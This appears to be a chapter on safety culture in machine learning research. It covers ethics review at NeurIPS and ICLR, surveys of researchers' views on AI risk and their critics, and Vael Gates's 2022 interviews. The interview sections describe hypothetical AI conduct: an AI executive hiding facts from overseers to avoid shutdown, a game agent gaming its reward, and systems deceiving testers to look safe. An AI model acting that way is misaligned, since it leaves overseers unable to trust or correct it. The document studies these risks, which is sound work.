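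The reviewers did not share a standard for what deserved a flag. That year NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees to test consistency. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in one committee and 22 in the other, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance would have produced fewer than one, so the reviewers were noticing something real, but each committee missed most of the papers the other flagged. When two ethics specialists examined the same paper, they disagreed about whether it raised an ethical issue in 26% of cases, and both found no issue in about 35%. The chairs eventually searched submissions for keywords to catch papers that reviewers had overlooked, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

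Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in two thirds of them and removing something in 6%. In 27% they asked for steps to reduce the harm, which could also mean a longer discussion of possible remedies. Authors who replied always accepted at least some of the suggestions that applied to them. The reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public, so the most contentious cases are probably missing.

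Ethics review continued after that, but the share of submissions that reviewers flagged showed no clear upward trend. It was about 2.9% in 2021, and NeurIPS (2023) put it at 4.37% in 2022 and 3.77% in 2023. In the datasets track, reviewers flagged 81 papers in 2022, and NeurIPS (2022) confirmed ethical issues in 31 of them. Reviewers flagged fewer papers in that track in 2023 even though submissions to it had more than doubled, which pleased the organisers. Authors may have learned to handle data with more care, or reviewers may have become less strict.

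### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 arrangement has largely survived. In its 2025 guidance for authors, NeurIPS confirmed that a separate section on broader impacts was optional. According to that year's call for papers, the checklist was part of every submission and did not count towards the nine-page limit. Under the checklist guidelines, papers submitted without it are rejected without review, but authors may answer "no" to a question. In 2026 NeurIPS told reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm.

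The conference has also had a Code of Ethics since 2023. The 2026 main track handbook applies it both to the conduct of research and to its wider effects on society and the environment. For that year's meeting, NeurIPS (2026) recruited volunteers to review up to five papers each for ethical problems, mostly within two weeks in July.

Other conferences adopted similar rules. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. In June 2025 it announced, in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers. Other researchers can then check whether an author's answers were accurate.

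### Did authors change their research?

There is plenty of evidence that authors changed their text, but for years nobody had checked on a large scale whether they also changed their research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, did this by following papers after rejection. They used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews. Between 2022 and 2026, ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of those papers and confirmed 446 matches by reading each pair. They then compared the two versions to see what the authors had done about the ethics concern.

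In 217 of the 446 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to it. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a passage on limitations. In the remaining 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures. Some had removed details that could identify people or sought approval from an ethics board, and others had added safety tests or restricted access to their data.

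Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version, which would go to different reviewers. The team invited 25 authors to interviews, but only three agreed, too few to generalize from. One of the three described peer review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

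The 17% figure probably understates the effect of warranted criticism, because some flags are mistakes. If ICLR's reviewers raised false alarms at the same rate as those at NeurIPS in 2021, about 35% of the flags needed no response, and the share of authors who changed their research after a valid flag would be about 26%. The study also leaves out people who abandoned a project because of a flag and those who made changes to get a paper accepted at the first attempt. But authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, so some of the 76 might have made the same changes without a flag. The study had no comparison group of unflagged papers to check this.

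ICLR reviewers raised ethical concerns more often over time. They flagged 107 submissions in 2022, about 3% of the total, and 1,100 in 2026, nearly 6%. This may mean that more reviewers considered ethics part of their job, but it could also reflect a change in what people submitted.

### Box-ticking or habit?

Critics of such rules expect people to do the minimum. Prunkl and colleagues, who were broadly sympathetic to the NeurIPS experiment, warned that a compulsory statement might lead researchers to treat ethics as a box to tick at the end of a project. There were precedents in research funding. When a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed work, very few mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Britain's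 national funding body later dropped the separate impact section from grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

A bad statement may be worse than none if it reassures people without good reason. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supported the requirement but warned that statements would be counterproductive if they became an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research.

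Defenders of impact statements reply that a norm has to start somewhere and that early efforts are bound to be clumsy. NeurIPS gave authors little guidance and few examples in 2020, yet three quarters of those who submitted theory papers wrote a statement though they were allowed to skip it. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that repeated practice would produce a generation of researchers who thought about consequences when choosing projects. The record of university ethics boards offers some encouragement, since researchers complain about their bureaucracy and inconsistency, but surveys suggest that most consider them useful and necessary. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) concedes that impact statements suffer from vague aims, biased authors and poor guidance, but still counts them as progress because data scientists can no longer presume that their work benefits the world.

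The 2020 requirement mostly failed to create a lasting habit, since about two thirds of authors stopped writing statements as soon as they could. But one year is a short time to form a habit, and a third of authors kept discussing harm in a field whose best-known papers had hardly mentioned it. The checklist still prompted them to do so, so it is hard to say how many had formed a habit and how many were responding to a weaker rule.

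Prunkl and colleagues hoped that writing about harm would affect which projects researchers took on, but nobody has followed the same researchers over several years to see whether it did. NeurIPS also did not ask anyone to work on safety. Even a sharp rise in the share of safety papers after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence about whether the statements had worked.

Most proposals for better rules try to give authors a stronger incentive or an earlier prompt. Prunkl and colleagues suggested prizes for good statements, and asked authors to cite them, because researchers already want citations. Nishi and colleagues proposed that authors confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag, so that a concern is not lost when a paper is rejected. They also proposed an ethics review before researchers collect their data and run their experiments. That would come closest to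 influencing what researchers choose to study, but conferences would have to find the reviewers. In 2021 NeurIPS needed 105 specialists to review fewer than 300 papers.

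## What did researchers say about AI risk around 2022, and can the surveys be trusted?

Machine learning researchers rarely wrote about harm unless a conference asked them to, but they may still have worried about it. Other researchers asked them directly in three surveys between 2019 and 2022. In two, more than two thirds of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. In the other, about a third thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Critics dispute how well the respondents represent the profession and doubt that the most quoted result, a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, means much.

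### Support for safety in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed to 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, of whom 524 (17%) answered. Those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 or had answered a similar survey in 2016. One in ten respondents received a $250 gift card by lottery.

Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operator intends. In their survey, 68% of respondents said it should be a higher priority than it was. Respondents could agree without expecting a catastrophe, and few engineers would want less trustworthy systems. The description was so broad that 15% of respondents called themselves very familiar with AI safety, which the questionnaire defined as having worked on the topic.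 Two years later, Hendrycks counted only about 2% of NeurIPS papers as safety research.

In the 2016 survey, 49% wanted safety to have a higher priority, according to Zhang and colleagues' shorter 2022 account (their 2021 version gave 47%). The 2016 questionnaire defined safety differently, so comparing the two surveys' figures doesn't show how much opinion changed.

Other answers suggest that many researchers felt some responsibility for how people used their work. For example, 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Past protests make such statements somewhat credible. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google did not renew the contract. This gives some reason to hope that professional norms can influence a company,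 although weapons are a much more concrete and familiar concern than a future system that escapes human control.

Researchers' stated views predicted their behavior less reliably when acting on those views took effort. In 2019, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication. Yet when NeurIPS made its impact statement optional in 2021, about two thirds of authors did not write one.

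### The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, had helped to run the 2016 survey and repeated it from June to August 2022. The series is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and received 738 responses, some of them partial. The response rate was again 17%. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so that the survey could cover more subjects without being too long.

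In the best-known question, the organisers told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. They defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

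The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and the mean was 14% because some people gave much higher numbers. 25% of respondents put the chance at zero, and 48% put it at 10% or more. Respondents were hopeful on the whole, giving an average of 24% to an extremely good outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance.

In 2016 the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was also 5%, but the mean was only 9%. So the typical researcher was no more worried in 2022 than in 2016, but worried researchers had become more numerous, more pessimistic, or both.

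Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had come to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). Respondents who were asked how likely AI advances were to cause this gave a median estimate of 5%. Others, who were asked how likely it was to happen because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%.

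These two answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. But different people answered the two questions, and many answers were near 5% or 10%, so swapping a few respondents could have moved either median from one number to the other. The gap could also arise because people tend to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Under either explanation, the 10% figure does not show that researchers thought the risk was double the 5% figure.

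The survey's result on safety research is better evidence of a change in attitudes, because AI Impacts used the same wording as in 2016. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, from making algorithms easier to interpret to research on existential risk and public policy. In 2022, 69% of respondents thought society should prioritise such research "more" or "much more", compared with 49% in 2016.

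The whole increase was in the share choosing "much more", which rose from 14% to 33%, while the share choosing "more" stayed at 35%. The share content with the current level fell from 38% to 20%. Some of this may reflect turnover, since the conferences had grown enormously and many of the people who published at them in 2021 had not been in the field in 2015.

Support for safety research had risen by twenty percentage points before most of the courses and prizes that began around 2022 could have had any effect. If support kept rising afterwards, evaluators cannot credit these programmes with all of the later increase.

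### An important problem for somebody else, or for later

AI Impacts also asked about the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for alignment research. Russell argued that the danger comes from machines that are very good at making decisions but have the wrong objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme to score better on what the objective does include. Like King Midas, the designers get exactly what they asked for. He also made the familiar point that a capable system has reason to acquire resources and keep itself running.

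Most respondents thought the problem Russell described was important. AI Impacts reported that 37% called it very important and another 21% placed it among the most important in the field. Only 18% thought it was unimportant or not a real problem. But just 27% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

One possible reason is that most respondents expected to have plenty of time. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, and the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years after that. Waiting can be sensible when methods go out of date quickly. Hendrycks answered that people and research cultures last longer than methods, but many respondents would not have heard this argument.

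Difficulty may be another reason. In the same survey, 57% thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 14% thought it was easier. A researcher can think a problem is very important but see no way to make progress on it before the next conference deadline. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to explain their answers, so their reasons are better judged from other evidence, such as 97 interviews with researchers from the same year.

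The gap is also smaller if one counts the 33% who thought the problem was as valuable as others in AI, which brings the share who rated it at least equally valuable to 60%. If anything like 60% of the field had believed this and acted on it, far more than 2% of NeurIPS papers would have been about safety. Not everyone who values a problem needs to work on it, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something other than a low opinion of alignment was keeping researchers away. This favours Hendrycks's approach of supplying clear problems and ways to measure progress over trying to convince researchers that the risk is real.

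### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). They asked respondents to agree or disagree with controversial statements, with no neutral option, and then to guess what percentage of the field would agree. Comparing these guesses with the real answers shows where researchers misjudged one another.

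This survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, was completed by 480 people, but Michael and colleagues reported only the answers of the 327 who had written at least two papers in the previous three years for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. These 327 were about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that standard.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
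|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on related disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| It is unethical to build and release a system that is easy to misuse | 59% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
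| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The percentages for agreement leave out people who did not take a side. The statement about catastrophe is also easy to agree with, since an event can be plausible without being likely. The statement covers a faulty missile warning system as well as a machine that seizes power. Twenty-three percent of all respondents considered such a catastrophe plausible and also expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world.

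Respondents estimated their colleagues' views on catastrophe and AGI almost exactly. They knew that a minority took catastrophe seriously, and roughly how large it was. There was no hidden majority of worried researchers who kept quiet because each felt alone, so trying to change the field's culture by publicizing how many were already worried would have told researchers little they didn't know.

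Almost nine in ten respondents thought the field focused too much on benchmarks, yet authors went on competing for the best scores. Respondents had guessed that a clear majority agreed with them, so ignorance of other people's opinions does not explain this well. More likely, no author can safely stop chasing scores while reviewers still expect them, and the reviewers are largely the same people as the authors. Changing attitudes may therefore not be enough to make research safer, since a habit can survive even when most of the people who practise it think it has gone too far.

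The misjudgements on ethics and scaling look more encouraging for supporters of safety work. Respondents thought that nearly half their colleagues would say the main ethical problems come down to data and accuracy, but only a quarter did. They also greatly overestimated how many colleagues had faith in scaling. Michael and colleagues suggested that social media may amplify controversial opinions and make them seem more common than they are.

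They also offered a more mundane explanation, that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. All the average guesses in the survey were between 35% and 73%, so they were bound to be far off for any opinion that almost everyone or almost nobody held. The gaps in the table are therefore more reliable in direction than in size.

The sample was also far from random. The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, at a conference and through personal emails, and 37% of respondents had heard of it on Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Only 22% of respondents worked in industry. Researchers in industry probably have more faith in scale, so their small share of the sample may explain some of the apparent misjudgement about scaling.

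Michael and colleagues thought it best to treat the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling, because a person may agree with a statement partly to show which side they are on. Schein distrusted questionnaires about culture for a similar reason.

### Five out of six did not answer

In 2023 the ESPAI results became a popular talking point. The physicist Max Tegmark, among others, wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked this claim and objected that only 81 people had given a figure of 10% or higher, as quoted in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (2023). The journalist Mathias Sundin added in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) that only 162 people had answered the question. He divided this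 by the 4,271 people contacted to get a response rate of 4%.

Sundin's calculation is misleading, because most of the 738 respondents never saw that question. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, using figures mainly from the very similar 2023 survey. On average, 96% of the respondents who saw an ordinary question answered it. The 162 were therefore close to a random sample of all respondents, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Mitchell's objection is sounder, because Tegmark should not have treated half of the respondents to one question as half of all AI researchers.

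Non-response bias is a more serious problem than sample size, because researchers who answered the survey may hold different views from those who did not. On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Among all the researchers contacted, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 8%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower probability, to 91%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

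Neither extreme is believable, but we can calculate how strong the response bias would have to be to change the conclusions. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 32% instead of 48%. They would have to be about eight times as likely to respond for their true share to be 10%. The median is more sensitive to bias. If people who saw any risk at all were three times as likely to respond as people who saw none, half the profession would have answered zero. We can therefore be fairly confident that a substantial minority of researchers thought the risk was considerable, but not that the median researcher put it at 5%.

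Zhang and colleagues compared survey respondents with non-respondents in 2019 and found that respondents were more likely to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records. They did not consider the bias worrying. But it fits with what Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). She had ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey and suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to take part. This matters for a study of culture because senior researchers have more influence over what the field rewards.

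AI Impacts found other differences in 2023. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds, so their low response rate would tend to inflate the reported risk. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their absence would tend to lower the reported figure. AI Impacts thought both effects were small.

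A response rate of 17% is not unusual for this kind of survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. The ESPAI organisers did comparatively well, but a low response rate is still a problem even when it is normal.

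### Did the organisers attract people who agreed with them?

AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, and these funders have also supported work on existential risk. Scientific American reported that this made some researchers suspicious of the survey. Researchers worried about AI risk might be more willing to respond to an organisation they recognised, while sceptics might refuse. For example, Thomas Dietterich, a prominent sceptic and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

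The organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. If many sceptics had been quitting over the extinction questions, more people should have dropped out when they reached them.

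In 2022 Grace also sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. The logos made no consistent difference, and 8% or 9% of recipients responded to each version before reminders were sent. Grace admitted that this was not a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people replied, so it could not show whether a logo attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

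Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than people. In 2023 only about 10% said they had thought about it a great deal, the answer a committed safety researcher would probably choose. Grace then looked only at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

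This makes it very unlikely that enthusiasts produced the 5% figure. People who have hardly thought about a subject probably did not spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they were concerned about it. But the test cannot detect the absence of people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and refused to take part. AI Impacts asked people who had not responded to the 2024 survey for their reasons, and only twelve gave them. Two of the twelve wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research.

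Critics also suspected that the organisers might shape the survey to please their funders. Grace answered that much of the money went on paying respondents, who received $50 each in 2023, to reduce non-response bias. It would be odd to spend so much on removing a bias that the funders wanted. This is a reasonable reply to a charge of dishonesty, but it does less to answer the milder concern that people who spend their careers on existential risk will naturally write more questions about it.

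### The wording of the questions

Dietterich's main objection to the wording was that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Not every researcher believes this, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He was right that the estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome depends on this assumption. But the two questions about extinction that Grace added in 2022 did not include it, and the median answers were no lower.

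Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The questions do leave this to the respondent, and "severe disempowerment" could mean anything from enslavement to a comfortable life in which machines make all the important decisions. Grace conceded that it was unclear which outcomes people had in mind, and that the share who meant literal extinction might be low. Journalists who shortened the result to a "risk of extinction" therefore went beyond the evidence.

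People may also use small percentages carelessly. Grace discussed a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than when the question was asked in the ordinary way. If researchers behaved the same way, an answer of 5% would be weak evidence of what they believed.

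Grace thought this unlikely. A researcher who considered the risk tiny would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing a very small number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. She knew of only one study that had found the effect. These are good arguments, but nobody has tried the other format on a large sample of machine learning researchers, which would be an inexpensive way to settle the matter.

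The wording of the question about safety research has drawn less criticism, although it is more relevant to safety culture. AI Impacts asked how much "society" should prioritise such research. Respondents could ask for more without giving anything up, because the question did not mention what should receive less money or whether they would do the work themselves. The question about Russell's problem came closer to a real choice because it asked respondents to compare work on the problem with other work in AI, and support for safety was much weaker there.

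### Can machine learning researchers forecast at all?

Being an expert at building AI systems doesn't make someone an expert at predicting their effects. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Sundin compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the dangers of a jumbo jet, which they might have imagined but had no idea how to build.

The survey's own results support the critics. Grace reported in 2022 that respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability produced a combined forecast of 29 years, while those who gave the probability for a given year produced one of 46 years. Both methods elicit the same information, so firm and coherent opinions would have led to the same forecast. The combined forecast also moved thirteen years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a large change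 for an event forecast to be decades away.

Grace thought that most of the individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate because they varied so widely, but she still found them useful for two reasons. The surveys showed that some people who worked in AI were worried about existential risk, contrary to the frequent claim that none were. Governments also have to decide how to treat AI, and every decision involves a guess about the future, so she thought they might as well know what informed people would guess.

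For the study of safety culture, the sincerity of the forecasts matters more than their accuracy, because even a mistaken belief can influence which projects a researcher chooses. O'Donovan and colleagues argued that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. This objection is more troubling than doubts about accuracy, because respondents with no real opinion still have to give a number, so their answers may not reflect beliefs at all.

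O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers to describe, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. In the summer of 2024, only 3% of those who answered named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 11%. This is consistent with the ESPAI results, because someone can believe in a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about fraud or fake news, which are already happening. Together, though, the surveys suggest that few researchers would raise the risk themselves, even though many would accept that it was serious if asked. A safety culture depends on people who raise such concerns without being asked, for instance when they review a paper or plan a project.

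Grace's finding about people who had hardly thought about the subject shows that enthusiasts did not create the 5% median, but it also means that people gave the same answer whether or not they had considered the question. Many of them may have answered 5% to mean that they could not rule something out. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, could not reconcile the survey with the way machine learning researchers talked in public, which seemed "wildly out of step" with a belief that their work might well end in catastrophe. A commenter replied that the numbers might not express what the researchers believed all things considered.

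## Why were many researchers unpersuaded, and did talking to them change anything?

The 2022 surveys recorded how worried machine learning researchers were, but seldom why. In February and March that year, Vael Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, had long conversations with 97 AI researchers about their reasons. Gates also argued back, and emailed most of them months later to ask whether the conversation had changed anything.

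### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation did not mention AI risk, so as not to attract people who were already worried about it. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited replied, and thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people with time to talk. Many of the 97 researchers were early in their careers. Their average age was about 31, and 38 were doctoral students.

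The interviews took 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI, then asked whether AI would ever be general enough to do any job, including running a company. After that, Gates presented two arguments for concern, both about an imaginary AI chief executive.

The first, the alignment argument, was close to Stuart Russell's point about wrong objectives. The owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to put such wishes fully into mathematics. In a talk that June, Gates gave a real example from a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded an AI for scoring points and expected it to learn to race, but it circled in one corner, collecting bonuses that kept reappearing.

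The second argument, about instrumental incentives, was the familiar claim that a capable system has reason to keep itself running. Suppose people must approve an AI's plans based on a one-page memo. The AI predicts that certain facts would lead them to shut it down, which would stop it from making a profit. It therefore leaves those facts out, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

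*Interviews*, the project's website, summarises the results. The table gives the number of people behind each percentage.

| Result | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% | 96 |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% | 96 |
| Said at some point that AI this general would eventually exist | 75% | 97 |
| Accepted the alignment argument at some point | 58% | 95 |
| Accepted the instrumental-incentives argument at some point | 60% | 91 |
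| Might be interested in alignment research | 24% | 55 |
| Said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something | 41% | 58 |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs months later | 51% | 82 |
| Reported a new action at work months later | 15% | 82 |

The figures for how many people accepted the two arguments are high estimates, because they count anyone who agreed at any point. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the alignment argument in the same conversation.

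Unfamiliarity with AI alignment explains little of the doubt. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Roughly 64% of those who had heard of it accepted the argument, as did 53% of those who had not. A researcher's specialty may have mattered more. In computer vision, 11 of 19 researchers never accepted the argument, compared with only about 6 of 19 in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. People in reinforcement learning often see a system earn its reward in a way nobody wanted, so the argument may have described a problem they already knew.

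### "Every saturating function looks like an exponential"

About a fifth of the researchers thought AI would never become as general as Gates described, most often because they could not see it happening from current progress. In *Interview with cvgig* (Gates, 2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist expected such systems, but not for at least fifty years. The researcher said that "every saturating function looks like an exponential at the beginning", meaning that fast growth looks the same at first whether or not it will level off. Deep learning, the method behind recent advances, might be stuck in ten years, in this researcher's view.

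When researchers said human intelligence was special, Gates replied that evolution had produced it without any understanding of how it worked, and that engineers are often more efficient than evolution. Of the 30 people who said at some point that general AI would never exist, nine also estimated when it might. Progress since 2022 has weakened this objection more than any of the others.

Some researchers also doubted that anyone could make a system safe before knowing what kind of system it would be. Gates partly agreed, since anyone who worried about alignment in the 1950s would have known nothing about deep learning and could hardly have made progress. Waiting would be sensible if general AI needed several more changes of method and three hundred years, but Gates thought it might take only ten to forty years.

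### Normal progress, testing and oversight

The most common type of objection to the alignment argument was that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Engineers have made many dangerous technologies tolerably safe by trying things, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because customers will not want a product that ignores their requests.

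Gates answered that the companies' incentives might be too weak to produce systems fully aligned with human values. Like Yudkowsky, Gates also warned that people might get only one try.

The neuroscientist, who shared the common complaint about chasing better scores, gave another reason not to rely on normal progress. Companies make a lot of money from small improvements in performance, so normal progress may include little work on understanding how the systems function. The neuroscientist expected interest in that work to revive once performance stopped improving, which would be too late if dangerous systems arrived first.

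Other researchers expected that people would test AI systems and add safeguards before releasing them, as in most engineering. This would catch a system that fails in an obvious way, but it is less reliable against one that behaves well because doing so helps it reach its goal. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, warns that an AI with unintended aims might deceive people and look safe in tests. The AI chief executive, for example, would pass any test that consisted of reading its memos. Researchers can reply that they will also examine the system's internal workings, but the neuroscientist thought that "we don't understand what these algorithms are doing at all".

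Some researchers answered the second argument with similar hopes. They said that nobody would give an AI an objective that made it resist being shut down, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Gates agreed that supervision was important but thought a system that could reason better than its supervisor might deceive the supervisor. The neuroscientist found it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit instead of people's happiness. But happiness is even harder to define than profit, and the neuroscientist agreed that simple objectives have "pathological consequences" in large, complex systems.

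### People are misaligned too

Many researchers pointed out that people also have conflicting values and often fail to do what others want. Societies have survived this, so the harm from a misaligned machine might have similar limits. The neuroscientist noted that companies and governments already abuse people all over the world, and doubted that society could ever agree on an objective for a powerful AI.

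Gates gave three reasons why AI might be different from people. Most people have little power compared with a very general AI. People choose how to build an AI, so they have a chance to get its values right. And humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be far stranger. The difference in power matters most. Societies control badly behaved people partly because no one person can overpower everyone else, so the comparison with people is reassuring only if the same remains true of machines.

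Another 17 researchers considered misuse a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and Gates thought this had influenced some of the comparisons. The neuroscientist worried about surveillance and automated weapons, and thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to make society collapse.

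These researchers could accept both of Gates's arguments and still be right about which danger was greater. Alignment would not prevent misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will obey a malicious user. The best argument for working on alignment anyway was that one more researcher might make a larger difference there, since Gates thought few people were working on it compared with the risks of existing systems. Someone who works to prevent misuse is already doing safety research in the broad sense that Hendrycks and Mazeika used.

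### Whose job is it?

Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded response, 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, so the 24% in the table is probably higher than the share in the whole group. If none of the 42 researchers without a recorded response was interested, the share was 13%. Three more people were already doing alignment research.

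Uninterested researchers often said alignment was not their problem to address, because they had other skills, priorities or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first, and others felt too far from the most advanced research to contribute. The neuroscientist accepted the alignment argument completely, and thought people who understand these algorithms have "a duty to stand up to these types of problems" if they arise. But this researcher did not think computational neuroscience was contributing to the danger, and said, "I have my own interests and priorities."

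Gates did not press the point, and admitted to not working on technical safety either. Specialisation is a reasonable defence for any one person, since the field would neglect other important problems if everyone worked on alignment, but it becomes weaker when most people rely on it. Many interviewees assumed that AI companies, governments or society in general had the matter under control, or soon would. Gates thought they might be interested to learn how small and poorly funded the safety community was compared with the groups building the systems.

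Almost all of the 13 potentially interested researchers said they would need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. They mostly wanted technical problems that suited their existing skills. For instance, a doctoral student working on statistical inference could add an alignment project to their current work much more easily than start again in a new field.

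Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to whether someone was interested in alignment research. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument said no to such research, as did 69% of those who never accepted it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the sceptics Gates asked were probably the more receptive ones. Even so, it supports Hendrycks's view that good problems would recruit more researchers than philosophical arguments.

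### Half a year later

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. Gates did not contact the other 11 again because they had already agreed to have their transcripts published. The email contained three yes-or-no questions, one of them about publishing the transcript, and 82 people replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action in their work.

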